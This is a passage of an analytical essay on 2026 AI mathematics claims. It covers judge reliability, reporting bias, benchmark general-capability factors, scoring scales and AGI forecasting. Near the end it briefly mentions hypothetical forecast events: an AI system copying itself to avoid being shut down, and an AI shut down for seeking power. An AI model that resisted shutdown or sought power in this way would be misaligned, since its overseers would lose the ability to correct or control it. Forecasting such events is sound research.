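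They then made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and published the failures as well.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (sets with different totals) | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | unresolved | 0 of 172 |

Astra solved five conjectures in all, for more than $220,000. Extra attempts helped with a few problems, but Astra still seems unable to solve most of the set at these budgets. Astra solved Problem 74 every time, and Bloom's first reading suggests that it used three different arguments, so that success was clearly not luck.

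### How far to trust model judges

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. Four AI models independently judged each of the 574 submissions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average solve rate across the judges, 14.0%. The table shows how many problems each judge counted as solved.

| Judge | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | The other five models together |
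|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9 | 5 | 22 |

Astra's total ranges from 9 to 15 depending on the judge, though all the judges read the same submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous judge of OpenAI's two models, including itself, and by far the harshest judge of the others. OpenAI's models received 73% of Sol's "solved" verdicts, compared with 37% to 42% of the other judges'. Sol may favour arguments written the way it would write them, or it may be better at spotting mistakes in weaker work. Only people checking the proofs could determine which explanation is right.

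Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly overcount solutions when few problems have been solved. Suppose a system solves 4 of the 82 problems, and a judge recognises all four but also accepts 8% of the 78 failures. The judge will report about ten solutions, about six of them false. Requiring all four judges to agree would eliminate nearly all of these errors if the judges made mistakes independently. But models trained on much the same text may overlook the same flaw in a solution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't reveal the error rate, and that independent experts still need to check the results.

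Model verdicts are still useful for deciding which proofs experts should read first, such as the eight Astra solutions that all four judges accepted. They also give some support to Astra's first place, since every judge ranked it highest, though two of them put it ahead by only two or three problems. They can't show that AI has solved 14% of a set of open problems.

The same caution applies to Ansatz, a system that *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) credits with all ten problems in First Proof's second batch. A model accepted nine of the solutions, whereas official entries had to satisfy human referees. The tenth solution was only partial.

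Testing judges on proofs that people have already graded can show how often the judges are wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this with the First Proof referees' reports. But its test includes only submissions on which the referees agreed, so a model that does well on it may do worse on difficult cases.

### OpenAI's claims in 2026

In May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what it called "a selection" of results on long-standing problems, from packing spheres in many dimensions to the limits of quantum games. The company said finding all the solutions cost roughly $2,000, and it supplied Lean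 proofs. Willison (2026), who understood the $2,000 as the cost of each result, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

The Navier–Stokes claim came on September 8. The official description of this Millennium Prize problem contains four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the prize question.

| Statement | Setting | Outside force | What must be proved |
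|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite space | none | the flow always stays smooth |
| B | a repeating box | none | the flow always stays smooth |
| C | infinite space | smooth force allowed | the flow can break down |
| D | a repeating box | smooth force allowed | the flow can break down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. In its proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. Without the force, the fluid would stay at rest. The proof therefore doesn't decide A or B, which assume no outside force, and nobody has yet shown whether the speed of a moving fluid can grow without limit in that case.

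About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's researchers assigned the four statements to separate groups and later passed the best ideas between groups, so they steered the work somewhat, though they don't claim to have supplied any mathematics. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in which a force also acts on the fluid. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first and denies seeing their work before the two mathematicians released it, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

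On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 related sets of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI made three more claims on October 26. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Another was a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics. OpenAI has kept that proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, so outsiders can't yet give the claim much weight.

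### What mathematicians have confirmed since

The unit-distance result has the strongest support. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, and other researchers have already built on it. In one later paper, Bloom and three colleagues show that a well-known conjecture about sums and products is false for real numbers.

The Navier–Stokes proof is less fully confirmed than its Lean certificate suggests. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the computer check doesn't cover the proof that people have been struggling to read.

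Nobody appears to have published a count of the October results confirmed by independent experts. About 42% have Lean proofs, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The three had no Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish an error rate, because experts have read so few of the manuscripts closely.

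Kevin Buzzard, who had doubted that Olympiad skill would carry over to research, looked at thirty of the number theory manuscripts. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of them had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that nobody has formalised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

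People can now check a proof without understanding it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson is fairly sure the proof is right because it has a Lean certificate. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found much of the manuscript unclear.

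### Ten solutions out of how many?

Tao calls the habit of announcing successes and not failures "reporting bias". Adamczewski and Bloom, who quote him, describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Ten solutions would point to a system that rarely fails on such problems if it made ten attempts, but would mean that it fails 99% of the time if it made a thousand.

In an invented example, a company announces ten solved problems and doesn't say how many it tried. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the system can solve 20% of problems of this kind, and a 90% chance that it can solve only 1%. The company would announce ten results in either case, as long as it had at least ten. The table shows how the forecast should change depending on how many problems the company tried.

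| Problems tried | Chance of at least ten solutions, stronger system | Same, weaker system | Likelihood ratio | New forecast for the stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | under 0.00001% | over 10 million | over 99.9% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 3% | 32 | 78% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 54% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 2,000 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 1.0 | 10% |

The same announcement can provide overwhelming evidence or none. If the company revealed that it had solved exactly ten of 1,000 problems, the forecaster could almost rule out the stronger system, which would have solved about 200.

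OpenAI said in October that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The 372 published results are 9.3% of that total, and the problems it claims to have fully solved are about 6%. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but note that it is far below the 45% rate in OpenAI's earlier announcement. Neither the 9.3% nor the 6% is a proper success rate. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that the company published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may also have solved less interesting problems.

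It also matters who chose the 4,000 problems, because a system that picks its own problems may pick the ones it can solve. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had proposed them itself, and Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures as well, which would let others see what kinds of problem the model can't solve.

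### Neglected problems and famous ones

A problem can stay open for fifty years because it is very hard, or because nobody has seriously tried to solve it. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and were solved by straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But three of them, including the unit-distance conjecture, were famous problems with many papers about them, and he calls their solution "a watershed moment".

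Suppose, again with invented numbers, that routine combinations of known methods would solve 20% of neglected problems but only 1% of famous ones that experts have worked on for decades. A system limited to such combinations would solve about two out of ten neglected problems, but would have less than a 10% chance of solving any of ten famous ones. One success on a list of famous problems chosen in advance can therefore be stronger evidence than two on a list of neglected ones.

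Years of expert work can also make a famous problem easier, because the resulting papers may already contain most of the solution. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI had tried all the unsolved ones, and moved its agents to Navier–Stokes after they solved a related problem. So its success is less surprising than solving a Millennium problem picked at random would have been. It is still very hard to explain as luck or routine work, given how many good mathematicians had tried.

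### What the results show about ability

Mathematicians disagree sharply about the October release. Alex Kontorovich, quoted by thezvi, said that a person who proved its main result on the Riemann hypothesis would receive a Fields Medal, "no questions asked". Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. The mathematicians are partly judging different things, since a badly written paper can contain a great theorem. The quality of the writing matters to people who hope to learn from the proofs, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can find them.

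People also disagree on a more basic point, which is how much of mathematics consists of solving problems someone else has stated. Daniel Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, writes that in his own work, discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it. All the benchmarks here supply the question. If OpenAI's model did propose some of its own problems, that would be evidence of the ability Litt describes, but nobody could judge it until the company published how the problems were chosen.

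OpenAI argues that better mathematical reasoning will make AI a stronger research partner in other fields too. The best support for this is how general the model seems to be. The company says it didn't train the unit-distance model specifically for mathematics, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays its statement that almost all the October results came from a single agent and a single prompt. As with the Olympiad gold, a success by a general-purpose model is harder to dismiss. But outsiders can't examine the unreleased model or its training, and formal proofs are easy to check, so companies can train models on them in bulk.

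Astra did better on the physics problems in OpenProblemBench than on the mathematics problems. The judge Qwen3.8-Max marked eight of the 36 physics problems as solved, and one of the 46 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of problems, since the mathematics list includes famous old conjectures such as Goldbach's from 1742, while many of the physics problems extend a construction that the question describes. The physics problems are only a small step outside mathematics, because they are highly mathematical and none requires a laboratory.

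The economist Kevin Bryan, whom thezvi also quotes, wants AI companies to do the same for medicine and batteries as soon as possible. That would be much slower than trying 4,000 conjectures, because somebody would have to run experiments.

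## What success on one task predicts about others

An Olympiad gold or a solved Erdős conjecture should change a forecast of general AI only if a system that can do one such task can probably do many others. Researchers can check this because they have run hundreds of AI models on many of the same tests.

### Ability, difficulty and the second success

People who design exams often use an item-response model. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

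chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

If a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a slope of 1, the chance is 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and 12% when it is two units below. A question with a steeper slope separates strong and weak test-takers more sharply.

Suppose a new AI system has an ability of either 2 or 0, and a forecaster assigns a 20% probability that it is 2. The system then solves a task with a difficulty of 2. A system with an ability of 2 had a 50% chance of solving it, and a system with an ability of 0 had a 12% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4.2, which raises the forecaster's probability that the ability is 2 to 51%. The table shows how much solving a second task adds, using invented figures for the second row.

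| Second task | Chance for the stronger system | Chance for the weaker system | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, equally hard | 50% | 12% | 4.2 | 81% |
| Close relative of the first | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 54% |
| The same task again | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 51% |

The basic model assumes that, for a system of known ability, success on one task doesn't change the probability of success on another. The first row follows that assumption. Two combinatorics problems from the same contest would violate it, because a trick or a batch of training examples that helped with one probably helps with the other. A weak system that has solved the first is therefore quite likely to solve the second. A forecaster who gave both successes full weight would reach 81% instead of the correct 54%.

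Even success on an unrelated task adds little evidence if the task is too easy. At a difficulty of −2, the stronger system would succeed 98% of the time and the weaker one 88%, again a ratio of only 1.1.

### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. In people it typically accounts for 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

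AI models show the same pattern, often more strongly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found one dominant factor in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, and cites Ilić and Gignac's earlier analysis of 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023 and estimated missing data from similar models.

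| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | recent ones | about half |

These figures exaggerate how well one success predicts a particular model's performance on other tasks. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer AI models beat older ones at almost everything, so any sample that spans several years will show strong correlations between tasks. Among models released within a few months of each other, a high score on one test may predict much less about the score on another.

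Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor in the scores was largely a proxy for model size. When Kearns accounted for size separately, that factor disappeared. The narrower abilities that remained predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than those extracted by an existing method that ignores measurement error. When a very large model passes a test, the result may therefore mostly reflect its size, which the developer could disclose without the test.

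*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also tracked the factor over time, using four benchmarks. The factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers began to train for long chains of reasoning. The 64% comes from only four models, which is too few to show that the factor has weakened or that AI models are becoming more specialised. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

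Some pairs of tests are barely related. In the same data, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge. WinoGrande, a large collection of sentences in the style of the Winograd schemas, had a correlation of 0.42 with competition mathematics, so WinoGrande scores account for about 18% of the variation in mathematics scores. Someone who used these ambiguous sentences to test general intelligence would have learned rather little about mathematical ability.

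### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by applying the item-response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the real scores.

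This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks. The scores determine only the gaps between values, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero and its slope to one. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17% for GPT-4, 59% for GPT-4.5 and 93% for GPT-5.

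Epoch AI has since rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

Capability estimated from ordinary benchmarks also predicts a model's METR time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. One result therefore helps predict performance on a different kind of task, but clearly less accurately than many results combined. Both percentages are higher because the models' release dates span a wide range, going back to GPT-2.

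A model's score on a test in one subject predicts its score in another subject almost as well as it predicts its score on a second test in the same subject. Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, although Epoch AI reverses the two figures elsewhere on the page.

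### What remains after the general factor

When Epoch AI removed the general factor, one smaller pattern remained, barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at doing tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern got the name "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

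The researcher's explanation is that Anthropic worked hard on coding and computer use, and that this didn't make Claude equally good at mathematics. Two broad explanations could account for why most scores still rise together. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

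A solved task should change forecasts about other tasks more in a deep world than in a contingent one. Suppose an AI company has a 30% chance of producing reliable legal briefs within a year. An Olympiad gold in mathematics might raise that to 60% in a deep world, but would leave it at 30% in a contingent world, where the medal would show only that the company had worked on mathematics. Someone who thinks the two worlds equally likely should raise the forecast to about 45%.

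Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, and thinks developers' spending on industry-specific training data may be stronger evidence. Neither settles the question, because training for one industry could still help in others. A new benchmark unlike anything in the training data would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what the data contain. The private Witness puzzles come fairly close to such a benchmark, and Opus 5 improved much less on them than on ARC-AGI-3. Cotra attributes AI's early success in mathematics to companies' ability to train in bulk on tasks that are easy to check, which also fits the contingent view.

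In a contingent world, AI could still become general, because companies may be able to keep adding skills as long as revenue pays for the work. A forecast of AGI would then depend more on investment and less on how well success on one task predicts success on others.

Uneven abilities are also a problem for the item-response model. A system with one underlying ability should rarely fail an easy task after solving a hard one, yet AI models have proved research-level theorems and still misjudged which of two decimals is larger. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems with the same average can fail very differently, one only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. They recommend testing a system on a wide sample of tasks and measuring how its success rate falls as tasks get harder, without assuming that a single "intelligence"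 explains the scores.

Dhar and colleagues also show that a model with a higher score on ARC-AGI doesn't necessarily rank higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. This is weaker evidence against a general factor than it seems, because voters may prefer an answer for its friendly tone or formatting rather than for the ability it shows.

### The exchange in *Nature*

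In an essay in *Nature* in 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that present systems already count as AGI. Their critics, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, describe an argument with roughly these premises:

- Observable behaviour is the right evidence for general intelligence.
- Broad success on tests, including the Turing test, is behaviour of the right kind.
- Current language models have that success.

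The critics reject the first two premises but accept much of the third, since they acknowledge strong scores, fluency across many subjects and some correct solutions to open mathematical problems. They argue that AGI has always meant flexible competence in new situations, that the same behaviour can come from very different processes, and that tests are easy to game. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

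An experiment from 1964 illustrates the point about processes. Psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. In a newer example, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their verdicts often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

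The pigeons and Deep Blue are good warnings against inferring too much from success on one task. They are less relevant to a system that does well on dozens of different tests, because no pigeon that sorts photographs could also write a program. The news example is more serious, because a system that can't tell when it doesn't know something will make mistakes that a test with clear answers may never reveal, and those mistakes matter under almost any definition of AGI. Still, a difference in process matters only when it leads to different results.

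Some of the critics' evidence is also weak or old. Their example of a Turing test pass is the 2014 chatbot Eugene Goostman, whose result is much easier to dismiss than GPT-4.5's in the 2025 experiment. They cite 2023 studies of workplace tasks, which concern much weaker systems. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

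The critics write that general intelligence would "presumably entail strong benchmark performance". That makes strong performance close to a necessary condition, so good scores must raise the probability that a system is AGI, at least a little. The correlations between benchmarks support this, but nearly all the correlated tests are well-specified and have clear answers, which supports the critics' caution. For Chen and colleagues' argument to work, success on those tests must also predict success in unfamiliar, badly specified situations, and a general factor computed from the tests alone can't show that it does.

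### Scores without a natural unit

Even if one number summarises a model's abilities well, the size of a change in that number may mean very little. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares AI scores with temperatures. Going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 21, but no one has shown that a ten-point gain on an AI index is always the same amount of progress.

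Epoch AI says a score increase from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. On that curve, with a slope of 1, an improvement from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and one from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would give different steps. The order of the models would hardly change, but the gaps between them could change in size.

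The choice of scale can make the same progress look gradual or explosive. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of about five points matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady gains on the index corresponded to exponential growth in the horizon. METR measured horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes was larger than all previous progress in AI on this measure, but it amounted to about 1.3 doublings.

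Changes to the tests also make trends harder to read. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, which could help explain why progress seemed to speed up that year, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' results on two versions of METR's test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a margin of error from 1.02 to 1.39. A trend line that joins the two without adjustment will bend where the test changed.

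Of the 71 measurements of AI progress in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so any mistake in those tasks or methods would affect them all, much as one trick could solve both combinatorics problems. Costa chose the sample, so the proportion describes only the audit, not all AI research.

The objection affects claims that AI is halfway to AGI, or that a new model was twice as big an advance as the last. Forecasts that extend a trend to a date also need a scale, but they can use one with a practical meaning, such as the length of a job. The objection doesn't affect the rank correlations, because those use only the order of the models.

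### How one result can lengthen one timeline and shorten another

In its first time-horizon study, published in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in the latest models. Some readers took this as a sign that AGI was near, while others saw it as evidence against the boldest forecasts.

One participant in an online debate about the study estimated when AGI would arrive. OpenAI's o3 could then handle tasks of about 1.5 hours, and a month of work is about 167 hours, or 6.8 doublings away. If task length doubled every 3.5 months, AI would handle month-long software tasks in about two years. If AGI followed two years after that, it would arrive in 2029. With a doubling every seven months, it would arrive about two years later.

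Whether 2029 is early or late depends on a person's earlier forecast. Another participant suggested that someone who gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower that estimate a bit, someone at 20–25% should keep it about the same, and someone at 10% or less should probably raise it.

Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence can move forecasters in opposite directions when there are more than two possibilities, though with only two it should push everyone's odds the same way. In an invented example, AGI arrives in 2027 if progress is fast, in 2029 if it is moderate and in 2040 if it is slow. A measured trend like METR's has a 20% chance of appearing if progress is fast, 60% if it is moderate and 10% if it is slow. Two forecasters agree on these dates and chances but start with different views of how likely each speed of progress is.

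| | Fast (2027) | Moderate (2029) | Slow (2040) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster, before | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2027 |
| First forecaster, after | 39% | 58% | 3% | 2029 |
| Second forecaster, before | 5% | 15% | 80% | 2040 |
| Second forecaster, after | 6% | 50% | 44% | 2029 |

Both forecasters multiplied each scenario's probability by the chance of the evidence under that scenario, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. The measurement favours the moderate scenario, so the first forecaster's median moves two years later and the second's moves eleven years earlier.

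They would still have to be consistent. As another participant argued, anyone who would have lengthened their timeline if METR had found month-long tasks to be 20 years away has to shorten it, at least relative to that case, on learning that such tasks may be five years away or less. The order in which people learn things can also confuse them. One forecaster shortened their timeline after seeing an early version that showed only the fast recent trend, then moved most of the way back after seeing the slower long-run trend.

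By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, roughly three doublings in ten months. That is close to the faster estimate, though METR changed its set of tasks in between and the figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain.

### How well forecasters did

Some of the best data on forecasters come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) and experts in AI and other fields. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviewed the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

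The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* explains. The table gives the probabilities both groups assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
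| The score it reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average, which Longterm Wiki also reports | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' 8.6% for an Olympiad gold was close to Christiano's 8% from earlier that year. Multiplying the four ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the questions as independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that language models would soon stop improving, could have caused all four misses. Three of the questions are about scores that tend to rise together as language models improve, so the table is closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to four. The superforecasters' skill on other subjects was also a poor guide to how they would do on AI.

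Long-range forecasts have since moved a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that AI models mostly drafted and people checked, reviews the changes. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

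The same researchers put these two events 69 years apart, which is odd. Full automation requires companies to adopt the machines as well as have them, but few people would expect adoption alone to take most of a lifetime. Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same event in different ways can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the wording can matter as much as a year of rapid progress. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, which makes the direction of the change more reliable than the dates themselves.

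In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP, a standing panel of experts it had introduced in November 2025. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so these dates can't be compared directly with forecasts for systems that only have to match a typical adult.

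### Looking for events that would change minds

Forecasters can ask beforehand which events would change their forecasts most. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this from May 2022 to October 2023 in a study of "conditional trees". Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 if each event happens and if it doesn't.

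The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how far each outcome would move the forecast and how likely that outcome is. A question scores low if it asks about an event that would triple the estimate but has one chance in a thousand of happening, or about one that everybody expects. Questions that came from the interviews and resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

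That is a large relative improvement, but it is based on eight people, and nine times a tiny amount can still be small. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the four most informative questions to the public: whether AI will take administrative power away from people before 2030, whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years until 2030, whether somebody will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it sought power, and whether the response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 will be insufficient. None of the four is about a test score or a challenge task. However, the study was about extinction, and a solved task might be better evidence of when AGI will arrive than of whether it will kill people.

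Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, measured how much the answer to a single question could reduce disagreement between two groups. Their 22 participants included AI experts who gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest would be a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

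Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the best questions they found to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Christiano's promise about the Olympiad implies a shift of similar size. He would have moved 15 points after a gold and 1.3 points the other way without one. He gave the gold an 8% chance, so he could expect to move by about 2.4 points on average.
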